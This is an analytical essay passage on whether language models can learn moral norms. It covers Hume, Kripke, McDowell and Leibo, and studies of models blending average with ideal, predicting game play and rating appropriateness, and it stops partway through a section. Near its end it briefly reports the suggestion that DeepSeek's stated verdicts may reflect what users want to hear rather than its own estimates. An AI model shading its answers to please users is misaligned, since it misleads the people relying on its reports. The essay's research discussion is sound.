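Hume asked his readers to examine a wilful murder and find the vice in it. He thought they would find motives, intentions and actions, but no vice until they looked into themselves and found a "sentiment of disapprobation". That sentiment is a matter of fact, and people often write about their sentiments, so a model can learn what they disapprove of. On this account, however, judging the murder vicious means having the feeling oneself, which is different from knowing that others have it. Other readings are possible, and the Stanford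 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* describes heated debate about what Hume meant by his main claims.

Two of Hume's other arguments are directly about patterns. In one, an oak drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually grows taller than the parent tree and kills it. The parent tree caused the sapling to exist and the sapling then destroyed it, as happens when a child murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concluded that the wrongness of the murder does not lie in the relations between the two parties. To the objection that a sapling has no will, he answered that a will only gives the same relations a different cause. That answer does not settle the objection, because an intention to kill seems to be a relation between killer and victim that no sapling can have.

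The argument about frequency is stronger. Heroic virtue is as unusual as extreme brutality, so rarity cannot be what makes an act vicious. In a note on ingratitude, Hume asked whether an exception to a general rule is always wrong "for no other reason than because it is an exception". A learner that equated "wrong" with "seldom done" would classify running into a burning building to rescue strangers as wrong.

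### Two rules that fit the same cases

To judge whether a rule is justified, people first have to know which rule it is. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein that this is much harder than it looks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the argument starts with a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier answer the person gave fits both rules. *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg, 2020) discusses Wittgenstein's own example, a pupil who has learned to count up in twos and continues after 1000 with 1004, 1008 and 1012.

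The sceptic challenges us to name any fact about the person that makes it true that they were adding and not "quadding", even if their memory and arithmetic are faultless.

The same thing can happen with manners. Suppose an observer on a bus has seen four encounters:

| Seated passenger | Passenger who gets on | What the seated passenger does |
|---|---|---|
| aged 20, healthy | aged 75, unsteady | stands up |
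| aged 35, healthy | aged 80, with a stick | stands up |
| aged 16, healthy | aged 68, short of breath | stands up |
| aged 30, healthy | aged 28, healthy | stays seated |

One rule that fits all four cases is to give up a seat to anyone who would find standing harder. Another is to give it up to anyone at least 30 years older. A model that had learned the first rule could have the same loss on these cases as a model that had learned the second. The rules disagree when a 25-year-old on crutches gets on and stands beside a healthy 70-year-old who is seated. The older passenger should stand under the first rule but may stay seated under the second.

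Suppose the 70-year-old stays seated. If a norm is whatever people regularly do, this is a fifth piece of data that counts against the rule about need and in favour of the rule about age, and nobody has done anything wrong. But if these passengers follow the rule about need, the 70-year-old has broken it. The record of who stood and who sat is the same either way.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom made this a general objection to the view that being bound by a norm just means behaving in a regular way. He argued that any stretch of behaviour fits more than one pattern. Whatever a person does next will continue one of these patterns and break another, so anyone who calls it a mistake has already chosen, on other grounds, which pattern counts.

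The sceptic in Kripke's book argues that what people are disposed to do, meaning what they would do if the occasion arose, cannot settle which rule they are following any more than what they have done can. He gives three reasons. Dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People may also be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7 seems to be adding badly, but a theory that reads the rule off the dispositions has to treat these answers as correct applications of some other rule. Most importantly, a disposition is a fact about what someone will answer, while a rule settles what they should answer. The same reasons apply to language models, because a model's output probabilities are dispositions in this sense. If the argument is right, even a full list of what a model would write after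 every possible prompt would not settle which rule it was following.

In practice, both children and machines tend to favour simple rules, and nobody expects bus-seat etiquette to change when the numbers reach 57. A preference for simplicity eliminates rules like "quus", but it is less help in choosing between a rule based on need and one based on age, which are about equally simple. The sceptic also rejects simplicity as an answer to the original challenge, which was to explain what makes one rule the right one, not how to guess it.

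Text offers more evidence than the observer on the bus had. Passengers write that someone "could hardly stand", or complain about a fit pensioner who ignored a pair of crutches. Such remarks support the rule about need. But the sceptic can also ask what the words in an explanation mean, so each explanation needs another to fix its meaning. Kripke considers a person who explains addition as counting two heaps of marbles together, and the sceptic replies that perhaps this person always meant "quount" by "count".

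The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein relies on a community, whose members say that someone means addition by "plus" if they see that the person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. An individual can then be mistaken, since the others can point out the error. It is much less clear how a whole community could be mistaken about its own rule, which may not matter for "plus" but matters a great deal for a rule about slavery.

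Philosophers still disagree about how much of this is right. *Going on as one ought* lists several who deny that meaning is normative. They can accept that "green" applies correctly only to green things while denying that anything follows about what a speaker ought to do. If they are right, the objection that dispositions are merely descriptive is weaker against theories of meaning. It is just as strong in the bus example, because a norm about giving up seats is a claim about what people ought to do.

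### McDowell on words like "cruel"

The two rules for the bus could at least be written down using ages and crutches. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* that this may be impossible for some moral words. He was attacking a view about thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which describe an act and evaluate it at the same time. Croom (2010) explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that, on this view, such a concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, and a person could master the first without the second. An outsider with no feelings about cruelty could then learn which acts are cruel the way people learn which mushrooms are edible.

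Such an outsider would have to work with cases like a boy mimicking a classmate's stammer, a landlord serving an eviction notice on the morning of a funeral, and a woman returning a love letter with the spelling corrected. All three are cruel, but they involve different actions, relationships and harms. Changing the dressing on a burn causes more physical pain than any of them and is not cruel. Saying nothing can be cruel to a friend in mourning and kind to a friend who has just tripped on the stairs.

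McDowell claims that however many cases someone lists, there "may be no way" to group exactly those cases using only non-evaluative descriptions. Someone who has only the list may be unable to apply the word to new cases, unlike someone who sees its point. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives an example from Chinese ideas of filial piety, in which an elderly man dresses in bright costumes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch this several times, notice everything the performances have in common, and still not know why it counts as piety. McDowell thinks such understanding depends on sharing what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous, and when a remark is a rebuke.

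Philosophers call this the claim that moral concepts are shapeless. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that its defenders must also accept a radical form of holism, on which a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of another, and a form of particularism, which rejects general moral principles. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, doubts that shapelessness has anything in particular to do with evaluation. The word "jade", an example from Tsu, covers two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions, yet people use it consistently. If Väyrynen is right, moral words may be hard to define, but the reason would not make them a special obstacle for machines.

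### The reply from learnability

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith take the opposite view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People see a limited number of examples of a concept and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common which the learner has come to recognise, even if nobody can put it into words. They argue that nobody could learn the concept without such a pattern.

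The common element can be a set of alternative features rather than one simple feature. Wittgenstein argued that games share no single feature and are connected only by overlapping similarities. Suppose there are only four games, where the first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature belongs to all four, but every game has F1 or F2 or F3. That "or" statement is a pattern, and a real concept might involve one with thousands of clauses.

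They also argue from consistency. People change their moral verdicts in response to ordinary facts. Someone may think a friend was wrong to break a promise, change their mind on learning that breaking it saved a life, and change it back on learning that many more people died as a result. People also demand consistency from one another. Those who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and those who object to contraception as unnatural have to explain why they accept spectacles. It would be incredible for people to apply the word "wrong" as consistently as they do if the acts they call wrong had nothing in common at the level of ordinary facts.

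Tsu sides with McDowell, or at least thinks that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not refuted him. If a pattern is simple enough for a person to learn, it is odd that nobody has written it down. Studies by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn the features of typical examples rather than a feature common to all examples, which would explain why they identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds. Other researchers think that competence consists of rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly", which a person drops on hearing that the bird is a penguin. Tsu also observes that McDowell's claim is the weaker one, since he says only that there need not be a pattern, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith say there must be one.

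A machine that could recognise cruelty in new cases as well as a thoughtful person does, including cases unlike anything in its training, would help Jackson, Pettit and Smith more than McDowell. The machine would be a finite set of numbers and operations, which an engineer could list in full without using the word "cruel". It would therefore amount to a pattern of the sprawling kind that Jackson, Pettit and Smith predict, and Tsu could no longer complain that nobody had produced one. However, the list might run to billions of numbers that no human could interpret. And since any test uses a limited number of cases, the machine might still go wrong on the next one, as the person who follows "quus" does at 57.

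McDowell could accept all this. He never denied that a pattern might exist, and he could point out that the model learned from sentences in which people already called things cruel, heartless or unforgivable. Even a description without such words usually comes from someone who knew which details mattered. The landlord's notice sounds cruel partly because the writer thought to mention the funeral. On this view, the pattern the model learned might be in how people respond to acts rather than in the acts themselves.

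A harder test would give the machine neutral descriptions of events that record every movement and remark, without selecting any for moral interest, together with people's verdicts on whether some of the events were cruel. If it could extend those verdicts to unusual new events, that would show that an outsider can learn to apply "cruel". Failure would prove less, because the machine might just be a poor learner. Success with typical cases would also prove little, because a machine that had learned only typical features, as in Rosch's account, would get those right. None of these results would show that the machine had any aversion to cruelty, since, as Hume wrote of people, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it."

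### Norms as patterns of approval

Leibo and colleagues make the most developed case for building norms out of patterns in their theory of appropriateness, which models human decisions as pattern completion. In their theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval, even a raised eyebrow. A behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages its opposite, and that pattern holds generally among strangers. Norms can be explicit, like laws and proverbs, or implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation. People enforce implicit norms without being able to state them.

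On this theory, a norm is a pattern in how people react to behaviour, so, as on Bicchieri's account, it can survive even when most people break it. The idea that some obligations come from human arrangements is old, and Hume classed justice as an "artificial" virtue. The theory is encouraging for language models because text is full of sanctions. Complaints, compliments, gossip and restaurant reviews all record what people approve of, so on this view a good text predictor is learning from the reactions that norms consist of.

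The theory also allows for mistakes. The 70-year-old on the bus made one if the other passengers would generally disapprove. However, Brandom had argued that accounts based on sanctions face the same problem again with the sanctions themselves. Disapproving looks are behaviour too, and any finite number of them fits more than one rule. The passengers may be reacting to someone who ignored a person in need, or only to someone who ignored a pair of crutches.

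People also sanction the wrong person. Suppose the passengers glare at a young woman who stays seated because of an invisible heart condition. By their own rule about need they are wrong to glare, yet their glares are part of the pattern that is supposed to make the rule. Leibo and colleagues could answer that the passengers would apologise if they learned of the condition, and that the apologies are also part of the pattern. This handles the example, but someone could then ask what makes an apology correct. Leibo and colleagues have a reason not to keep answering such questions, since they hold that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness and do not offer theirs as an account of what people are really like.

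### An unjust convention that everyone enforces

Leibo and colleagues cite 2017 research by Linda Babcock and others, which found that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men do, are asked to do them more often, and agree more often. An extreme hypothetical case is an office where women always take the minutes. Everyone, including the other women, thinks a woman who declines is being difficult, but nobody minds if a man declines. New employees go along with the arrangement because it has always been that way.

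The arrangement meets every part of the definition of a norm, so in this office it is inappropriate for a woman to refuse. A machine that had learned the office's patterns perfectly would recommend that she take the notes.

Leibo and colleagues' theory allows for this. They write that what is appropriate does not neatly match what is morally good, and mention slavery as something people once considered appropriate. They also note that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. If a woman would lose more goodwill by refusing to take the minutes than the hour is worth to her, she goes along with it whatever she thinks privately. An unfair norm is still a norm, so this case is no objection to the theory as an account of what norms are, but the theory does not establish whether she ought to take the minutes.

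A critic inside the office can often find support in its other norms. The same colleagues probably take turns making coffee and would think it rude for one person to take half the birthday cake. The critic can ask why minutes are different, and a machine that had learned all these patterns might detect the inconsistency too. Much moral criticism probably works this way, which counts in favour of the theory.

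But an office's norms could themselves be unfair. If everyone there believed that men owed turn-taking only to other men, the critic would have no local norm to appeal to. Under the theory, her objection would be an attempt to change what people approve of. Leibo and colleagues think only collective action changes how strangers treat one another, so she could not succeed alone. Nothing in the theory would make her right before she succeeded. Many people would say that she was right from the start, and that this is why the change would be an improvement.

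Leibo and colleagues do not refute that thought. They think the search for a morality that everyone shares is unpromising, and they worry that building one into machines would mean one group imposing its values on others. The worry is reasonable, but in this office one group is already imposing on another, and a machine that learned the local norms would help that group continue.

### Whether the act would still be wrong if everyone did it

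*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) describes a questionnaire that psychologists in the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel have used to check whether someone treats a rule as more than a local custom. The experimenter describes an act and asks whether it is acceptable, how bad it is and why. The experimenter then asks whether the act would be acceptable if someone in authority said so, or if it took place somewhere else or at another time. Wearing pyjamas to school may become acceptable if the head teacher allows it, but hitting a classmate does not. Turiel and others argued that even young children make this distinction.

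Olson applies the test to machines, starting with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within hours it was calling feminism a "cult" and a "cancer". Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson argues that any system that learns its values only from data is lucky if it ends up with good ones, because bad data would have taught it the opposite just as readily.

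The proposed test trains the system first on situations with correct verdicts, then on the same situations with the verdicts reversed, so that the training data now says people should hit others with a bat. Some new examples add made-up exceptions, such as that it is fine to harm people in a coffee shop. The system should revise its verdicts about conventions, because conventions depend on what the people around it accept, but keep its verdicts about harm. Olson predicts that a system with no independent moral principles will simply adopt the reversed verdicts.

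Reversed training is a stricter test than asking a model whether hitting would be wrong if everyone did it. Many parents and philosophers have answered that question in print, so a model could answer correctly by repeating them. Reversed training changes the data the model learns from. It would probably corrupt a person too, but Olson points out that exposing someone to millions of such examples would take years or even lifetimes, whereas doing it to a machine is easy.

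Many norms are partly conventional and partly moral. Which side of the road to drive on is a convention, but once everyone has settled on the right, driving on the left can kill people. Olson accepts that a convention can become a moral norm in this way. If the country switched sides, a good learner would have to reverse its classification of driving on the left but still classify endangering others as wrong. Similarly, a gesture may be harmless in one country and degrading in another, so a learner has to update which gestures count as humiliating while still classifying humiliation as wrong.

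Leibo and colleagues would question the distinction itself. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, they hold that people feel violations of their culture's most particular rules as strongly as violations of the rules that all cultures may share, and do not easily tell the two kinds of rule apart. If so, people could sincerely call a local custom universal, and their answers would reflect how deeply they had absorbed it rather than whether it was more than a custom.

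The test also measures how firmly a system holds a view, not whether the view is right. Suppose the person who prepared the first round of training came from the office in the minutes example and labelled a woman's refusal to take the minutes as a moral offence. A system that still condemned her refusal after the second round would get full marks.

Olson raises the related objection that if developers give a machine its basic principles, the machine has them only because the developers said so, which is no better in kind than having them because people on Twitter said so. Olson replies that the principles should be extremely abstract, such as the worth of a human being, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook. Such principles would have protected Tay's successors from the crudest abuse, but everyone in the office could agree that all human beings have equal worth and still expect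 a woman to take the minutes.

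## How models mix what is common with what is approved

Olson's test assumes that a good learner keeps what people accept separate from what is right. People often mix a similar pair of ideas, the average and the ideal. When a parent asks whether four hours of television a day is normal for a ten-year-old, the parent is asking partly what other ten-year-olds do and partly whether to worry. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argued in *Normality: Part descriptive, part prescriptive* (2017) that the idea of normality generally combines the two.

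Language models learn from text written by people who mix what is common with what is approved, so they could learn to do the same. A model asked only what people usually do might then shift its answer towards what they ought to do, without any sign that it had done so.

In an early study, *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) tested ten models of English, French and Norwegian on sentences that paired gendered words with occupations. They compared the models' associations with a normative ideal and with official figures from four countries on who does which job. They supplied both standards. In later work, researchers ask the model itself for the average and the ideal, then check where its other answers fall relative to the two.

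### Measuring the pull towards the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, asked models three separate questions about everyday quantities such as hours of television. One question asked for the average (A), one for the ideal (I), and one simply for a number, which they call a sample (S). They measure the shift from average towards ideal as:

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

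The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between A and I puts all quantities on one scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is the ideal.

For daily television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. Its sample was 0.11 hours, or about seven minutes, below the average, which is 7 per cent of the distance to the ideal. People in a 2020 study by Bear and others gave an average of 3.38 hours, an ideal of 1.63 and a sample of 2.87, a shift of 0.51 hours, or 29 per cent of the distance. For sleep, where the ideal is above the average, people's samples shifted upwards.

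### The samples near 3

The television figures look reasonable, but others in the same table do not. GPT-4 put the average number of calories a person consumes in a day at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, then gave a sample of 3.7. Its sample for a night's sleep was 3.2 hours, and its sample for the percentage of middle-school students who are bullied was 3.35. When Sivaprasad and colleagues set the model to always choose its most probable output, it answered 30 of the 40 questions with exactly 3 and the other 10 with numbers between 2 and 4.

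A model that answered 3 to every question would do well on this test. GPT-4's average and ideal differed on 33 of the 40 questions, and on 24 of those 33, 3 lies on the ideal side of the average. Coin tosses would give a result this lopsided less than 2 per cent of the time. Many of the questions concern bad things, such as lies, bullying and smoking, for which GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero and an average well above 3. The prompt may simply have led the model to give a small number whatever the subject.

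The same problem affects a comparison with people. Sivaprasad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the human and GPT-4 shifts on these questions, and concluded that the model's ideals differ from people's. But if most of the samples are a default number, we can learn little about ideals from the shifts. GPT-4 also gave zero as the ideal for 19 quantities, while the average human answer was zero for only one. This is weak evidence that the model is stricter, because a human average stays above zero if even one respondent tolerates a little underage drinking.

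### The larger experiment

Sivaprasad and colleagues published an expanded version of the paper in July 2025 under a new title, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. It covers 500 quantities in ten areas of life and uses a plainer sample question, such as how many hours of TV a person watches in a day. For 444 of the quantities, GPT-4 gave usable answers in which the average and the ideal differed. In 304 of these, or 68 per cent, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average.

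The new wording and wider range of questions make a default of 3 a less likely explanation. But a count of directions cannot rule out a general tendency to give low numbers, because many of the new questions are also about things people want less of, such as graffiti and noise complaints.

The average is also often a poor guide to what is typical. Suppose eight drivers in ten get no parking tickets in a year and the other two get five each. The average is one ticket, but most drivers get none. A model that answers "none" gives the most common number, but the measure counts this as a pull towards the ideal.

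Post-trained models tend to return a single default answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they told it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A every time, although it could describe the 70/30 split correctly. The answers that Sivaprasad and colleagues call samples may therefore often be default answers, which can differ from the average for reasons unrelated to any ideal.

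### An invented hobby

A different experiment avoids most of these problems. Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 about a made-up hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, each with a grade from A+ to D−. The hours came from a symmetrical distribution with a mean of 45. In one condition more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a third the best grades went to hours near the mean. Some prompts also included doctors' advice that matched the grades. The researchers then asked GPT-4 to report the average and pick a sample number, 100 times in each condition.

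| Best grades go to | Average reported | Average sample |
|---|---|---|
| more hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| hours near the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Neither a favourite number nor a skewed distribution explains why the samples moved with the grades. In the 2020 study, 1,200 people saw health grades for amounts of a made-up activity and gave the first number that came to mind. Their answers also moved towards the better grades.

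The effect was uneven, though. GPT-4's samples moved down by 8.5 hours but up by only 1.8. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, gave samples slightly above the average even when fewer hours earned better grades. Because the prompt supplied the ideal, the experiment shows that approval expressed in a prompt can affect an estimate, but not which ideals a model absorbed in pretraining.

The experiment most like Bear and Knobe's used their descriptions of teachers, dogs, grandmothers and other familiar things. GPT-4 rated each description from 0 to 7 for how average it was, how ideal it was, and how good an example of its kind it was. A teacher who captivates every class and gets students into good colleges scored 1 for average, 7 for ideal and 6.5 as a "prototypical" example. A dull teacher who basically knows the material scored 4.5 both for average and as a prototypical example.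 Across the eight kinds of thing, the combined rating for being a good example fell on the ideal side of the average in 39 of 46 cases. This is better evidence of a blend of average and ideal than the list of quantities, because it does not depend on the model picking a number at random.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked GPT-4, in the role of a doctor, to estimate recovery times from 35 sets of symptoms. In 26 cases, the estimate differed from the average in the direction of the ideal, which usually meant a shorter recovery. A hospital that relied on such estimates could send patients home too early. But some of the shifts are tiny. For symptoms that suggest a stroke, the average was 12.5 weeks, and the ideal and the estimate were both 12, a difference that rounding could produce.

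### Before and after post-training

If models do lean towards the ideal, the lean could come from pretraining or post-training. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of five Llama models on the 500 quantities. The table gives the share of samples on the ideal side of the average.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 64% |
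| Llama 2 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 78% |

Four of the five base models leaned towards the ideal more than chance would explain, and post-training increased the share in every case. Sivaprasad and colleagues infer that the effect seems to start in pretraining and that post-training strengthens it, though they leave its exact origin open. This would fit the idea that models learn the blend from ordinary writing.

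Post-training could also raise these percentages without making a model lean further toward what people approve of. Jang and colleagues measured how far models' answers strayed from a distribution the models had been told to follow, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the distance grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three successive stages of post-training. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* similarly reports that training on preferences reduces the variety of a model's answers. For things like parking tickets, where the typical number is below the average, a model that gives the typical answer more consistently will fall below the average more often and so appear more idealistic.

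Quantities such as sleep and exercise could help separate the two explanations, since the ideal amount is usually above the average. If post-training also moved samples upwards on these, a habit of giving low, typical numbers could not be the full explanation.

### Predicting what players do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that post-training changes what models predict. The study compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. It tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions by human players in four kinds of repeated game. In the bargaining games, for example, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value with each round of delay.

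For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible moves, such as "accept" and "reject", and calculated how closely these correlated with what the players did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers left out comparisons in which both models predicted poorly or either gave too little probability to the available moves.

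| Game | Human decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

Prompt format does not explain the result. Base models still won about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both received plain text or both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. The 235 comparisons are not fully independent, since 97 involve models from a single family, Qwen. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the direction of the result looks secure.

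The order reversed in simpler settings. On 2,416 games that people played only once, post-trained models were the better predictors 4.1 times as often as base models. For choices between lotteries, they were better 2.2 times as often. They also predicted better in the first round of the repeated games, before the players had any history with each other.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to what post-training rewards. Human raters favour cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so a post-trained model learns to predict behaviour that people endorse. Over many rounds, real players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and the base model keeps more of what it learned about such behaviour from text. The narrowing that Jang and colleagues found may contribute, but it cannot easily explain the reversal. In the one-shot games, the models had to predict what share of people chose each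 option, so a model that put nearly all its probability on one option should have done badly.

However, "normative" can mean either what people approve of or what a player should do to get the highest payoff, according to game theory. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, which is not the cooperative behaviour that raters are supposed to reward. The experiment shows that post-training moves predictions away from how people behave in long interactions, but approval is only one possible cause. Post-training may have made models better at giving textbook answers as well as more agreeable, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

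Games are also limited as evidence about morality, because nobody asked the players or any observers whether a move was right. A player who retaliates against a cheat may be acting fairly, and a player who accepts a poor offer wrongs nobody. The lotteries involve only one person. The human players also faced language models as opponents, mostly without being told, so their behaviour might differ from how people treat one another. A direct test would collect observers' verdicts on the same moves and check whether post-trained models predict them better than base models.

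### Stated verdicts and word probabilities

A model's stated verdict on a situation can also differ from the probabilities it gives to words of approval. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Rules in Language Models*, compared the two using 1,320 short descriptions of someone feeling an emotion in a court, hospital, school, workplace or welfare office, or during a police encounter. The descriptions varied the person's role, the strength of the emotion, and whether the person showed it in public. For example, a welfare applicant might feel very angry after an official rejects a claim.

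Fan and colleagues first asked each model whether most people would judge the feeling appropriate, inappropriate or "depends". They then gave it a sentence about how most people in that setting would consider the feeling, with the word for their judgement left blank, and compared the probabilities of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" filling the blank. If a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 2 per cent and "unacceptable" 6 per cent, the implied probability of disapproval is 6 / (2 + 6) = 75 per cent. The researchers could take both measurements on four models.

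| Model | Stated verdict "inappropriate" | Average implied probability of "unacceptable" | Cases where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 61% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 55% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31% | 43% | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 70% | 48% |

Claude's stated verdicts nearly matched its probabilities, while Llama's were somewhat harsher and DeepSeek's were far more lenient. Fan and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's verdicts may reflect what users want to hear, while its probabilities reflect a stricter norm. They add that only controlled comparisons of training methods could establish the cause.

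The two questions also offered different choices. Suppose a model labels 35 of 100 situations inappropriate, 30 appropriate and 35 "depends". If it leans towards "unacceptable" in all the unclear cases, it will label 70 situations unacceptable on the two-word test. Those are roughly DeepSeek's figures, yet this model's answers would be consistent. A fairer comparison would offer the same two options both times. Both questions were also about what most people would think, so even a real gap would be a difference between two estimates of other people's views, not evidence that the model secretly disapproves.

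Five graduate students judged 480 of the situations. They agreed only moderately, and less so when the emotion was of medium intensity. Claude's verdicts matched theirs best, so a strict answer may accurately reflect a strict norm.

Some of the norms the models reported also depended on power. Across the six models that gave stated verdicts, anger was more acceptable and fear less acceptable in people with authority, such as judges and caseworkers, than in the defendants and applicants who answered to them. A model could learn this pattern from accurate descriptions of how institutions treat people or from writers who think the difference is proper, and the test cannot distinguish between the two.

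## How well models predict what people find acceptable

Researchers can test whether a model predicts a norm by asking people and the model about the same behaviour and comparing the answers. They gathered the first large collections of people's judgements to train models. More recently, they have given models the same survey questions as people, and the best models' answers are closer to average American opinion than almost any individual American's. Models do much worse at predicting how opinion differs between countries and what people do when someone breaks a norm.

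### From rules of thumb to Delphi

Forbes and colleagues built *Social Chemistry 101* from 104,000 one-sentence situations, taken from two Reddit forums, a set of short everyday stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers wrote rules of thumb for each situation, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. They also labelled the rules in twelve ways, including whether the action was good or bad, how many people would probably agree, and how much social pressure people feel. Morality and pressure did not always go together, as workers marked some good or bad actions as up to the individual and some morally neutral ones as subject to strong pressure. The researchers then trained language models to write rules for new situations.

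In October 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that judged any situation a visitor typed into its website. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper describing it, Delphi's training data contained 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers, drawn from *Social Chemistry 101* and other datasets.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) published the main criticism a month later, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They compared Delphi's method to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging works there because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. Morality has no equivalent measurement, and average opinion can be bad. In parts of Europe most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn the same hostility. Talat and colleagues also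 objected to what they called "populism without democracy", since ethical views change through argument and nobody can argue with a model's verdict or hold it to account.

Jiang and colleagues had already defended Delphi in their paper as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captures what people think rather than moral truths. They acknowledged that its judgements mainly reflect English-speaking cultures in the United States, and they warned on the website against using its output as advice. They also thought that applying philosophers' theories to complicated real situations was "arbitrary and simplistic".

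This defence is unconvincing because Delphi gave verdicts like "you shouldn't" rather than claims a survey could confirm or refute, like "most American crowd workers would call this bad". Talat and colleagues argue that such a verdict is a prescription, whatever Delphi's makers call it. They also point out that Delphi did not distinguish between different kinds of "should". It gave "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which breaks a religious rule.

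Delphi also tended to judge actions as if they took place in their usual context. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, noted that Delphi treated asking people about their sex lives as inappropriate, though doctors do so at routine check-ups. Their dataset contains 155,000 norms that specify the setting, people's roles, and details such as age or social class. They gave crowd workers a behaviour and asked when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on shift. The norm for a combination of conditions cannot always be inferred from the norms for each condition separately. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and usually fine to drink soda while working, but a waiter should not drink soda while working.

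NormBank's "expected" label covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen. A bored student is likely to yawn in a lecture, but the yawn is unwelcome, so an annotator could reasonably choose either "expected" or "unexpected". A model trained on these labels would learn to mix descriptive and injunctive norms.

### A model among 555 raters

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) left out the roles and kept the settings. They combined 37 behaviours, such as drinking water, flirting and fighting, with 15 situations, such as on a bus, in church and at a job interview, to produce 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 adults in the United States (the same number by coincidence) each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

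In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average human rating of every scenario, then averaged its answers. The estimates had an R² of 0.89, which means they accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human averages. The researchers also compared how far the model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the group average. GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than any of the 555 people. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, which is how people had answered, it was still closer than 553 of them.

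They repeated the test on three newer models in August 2025.

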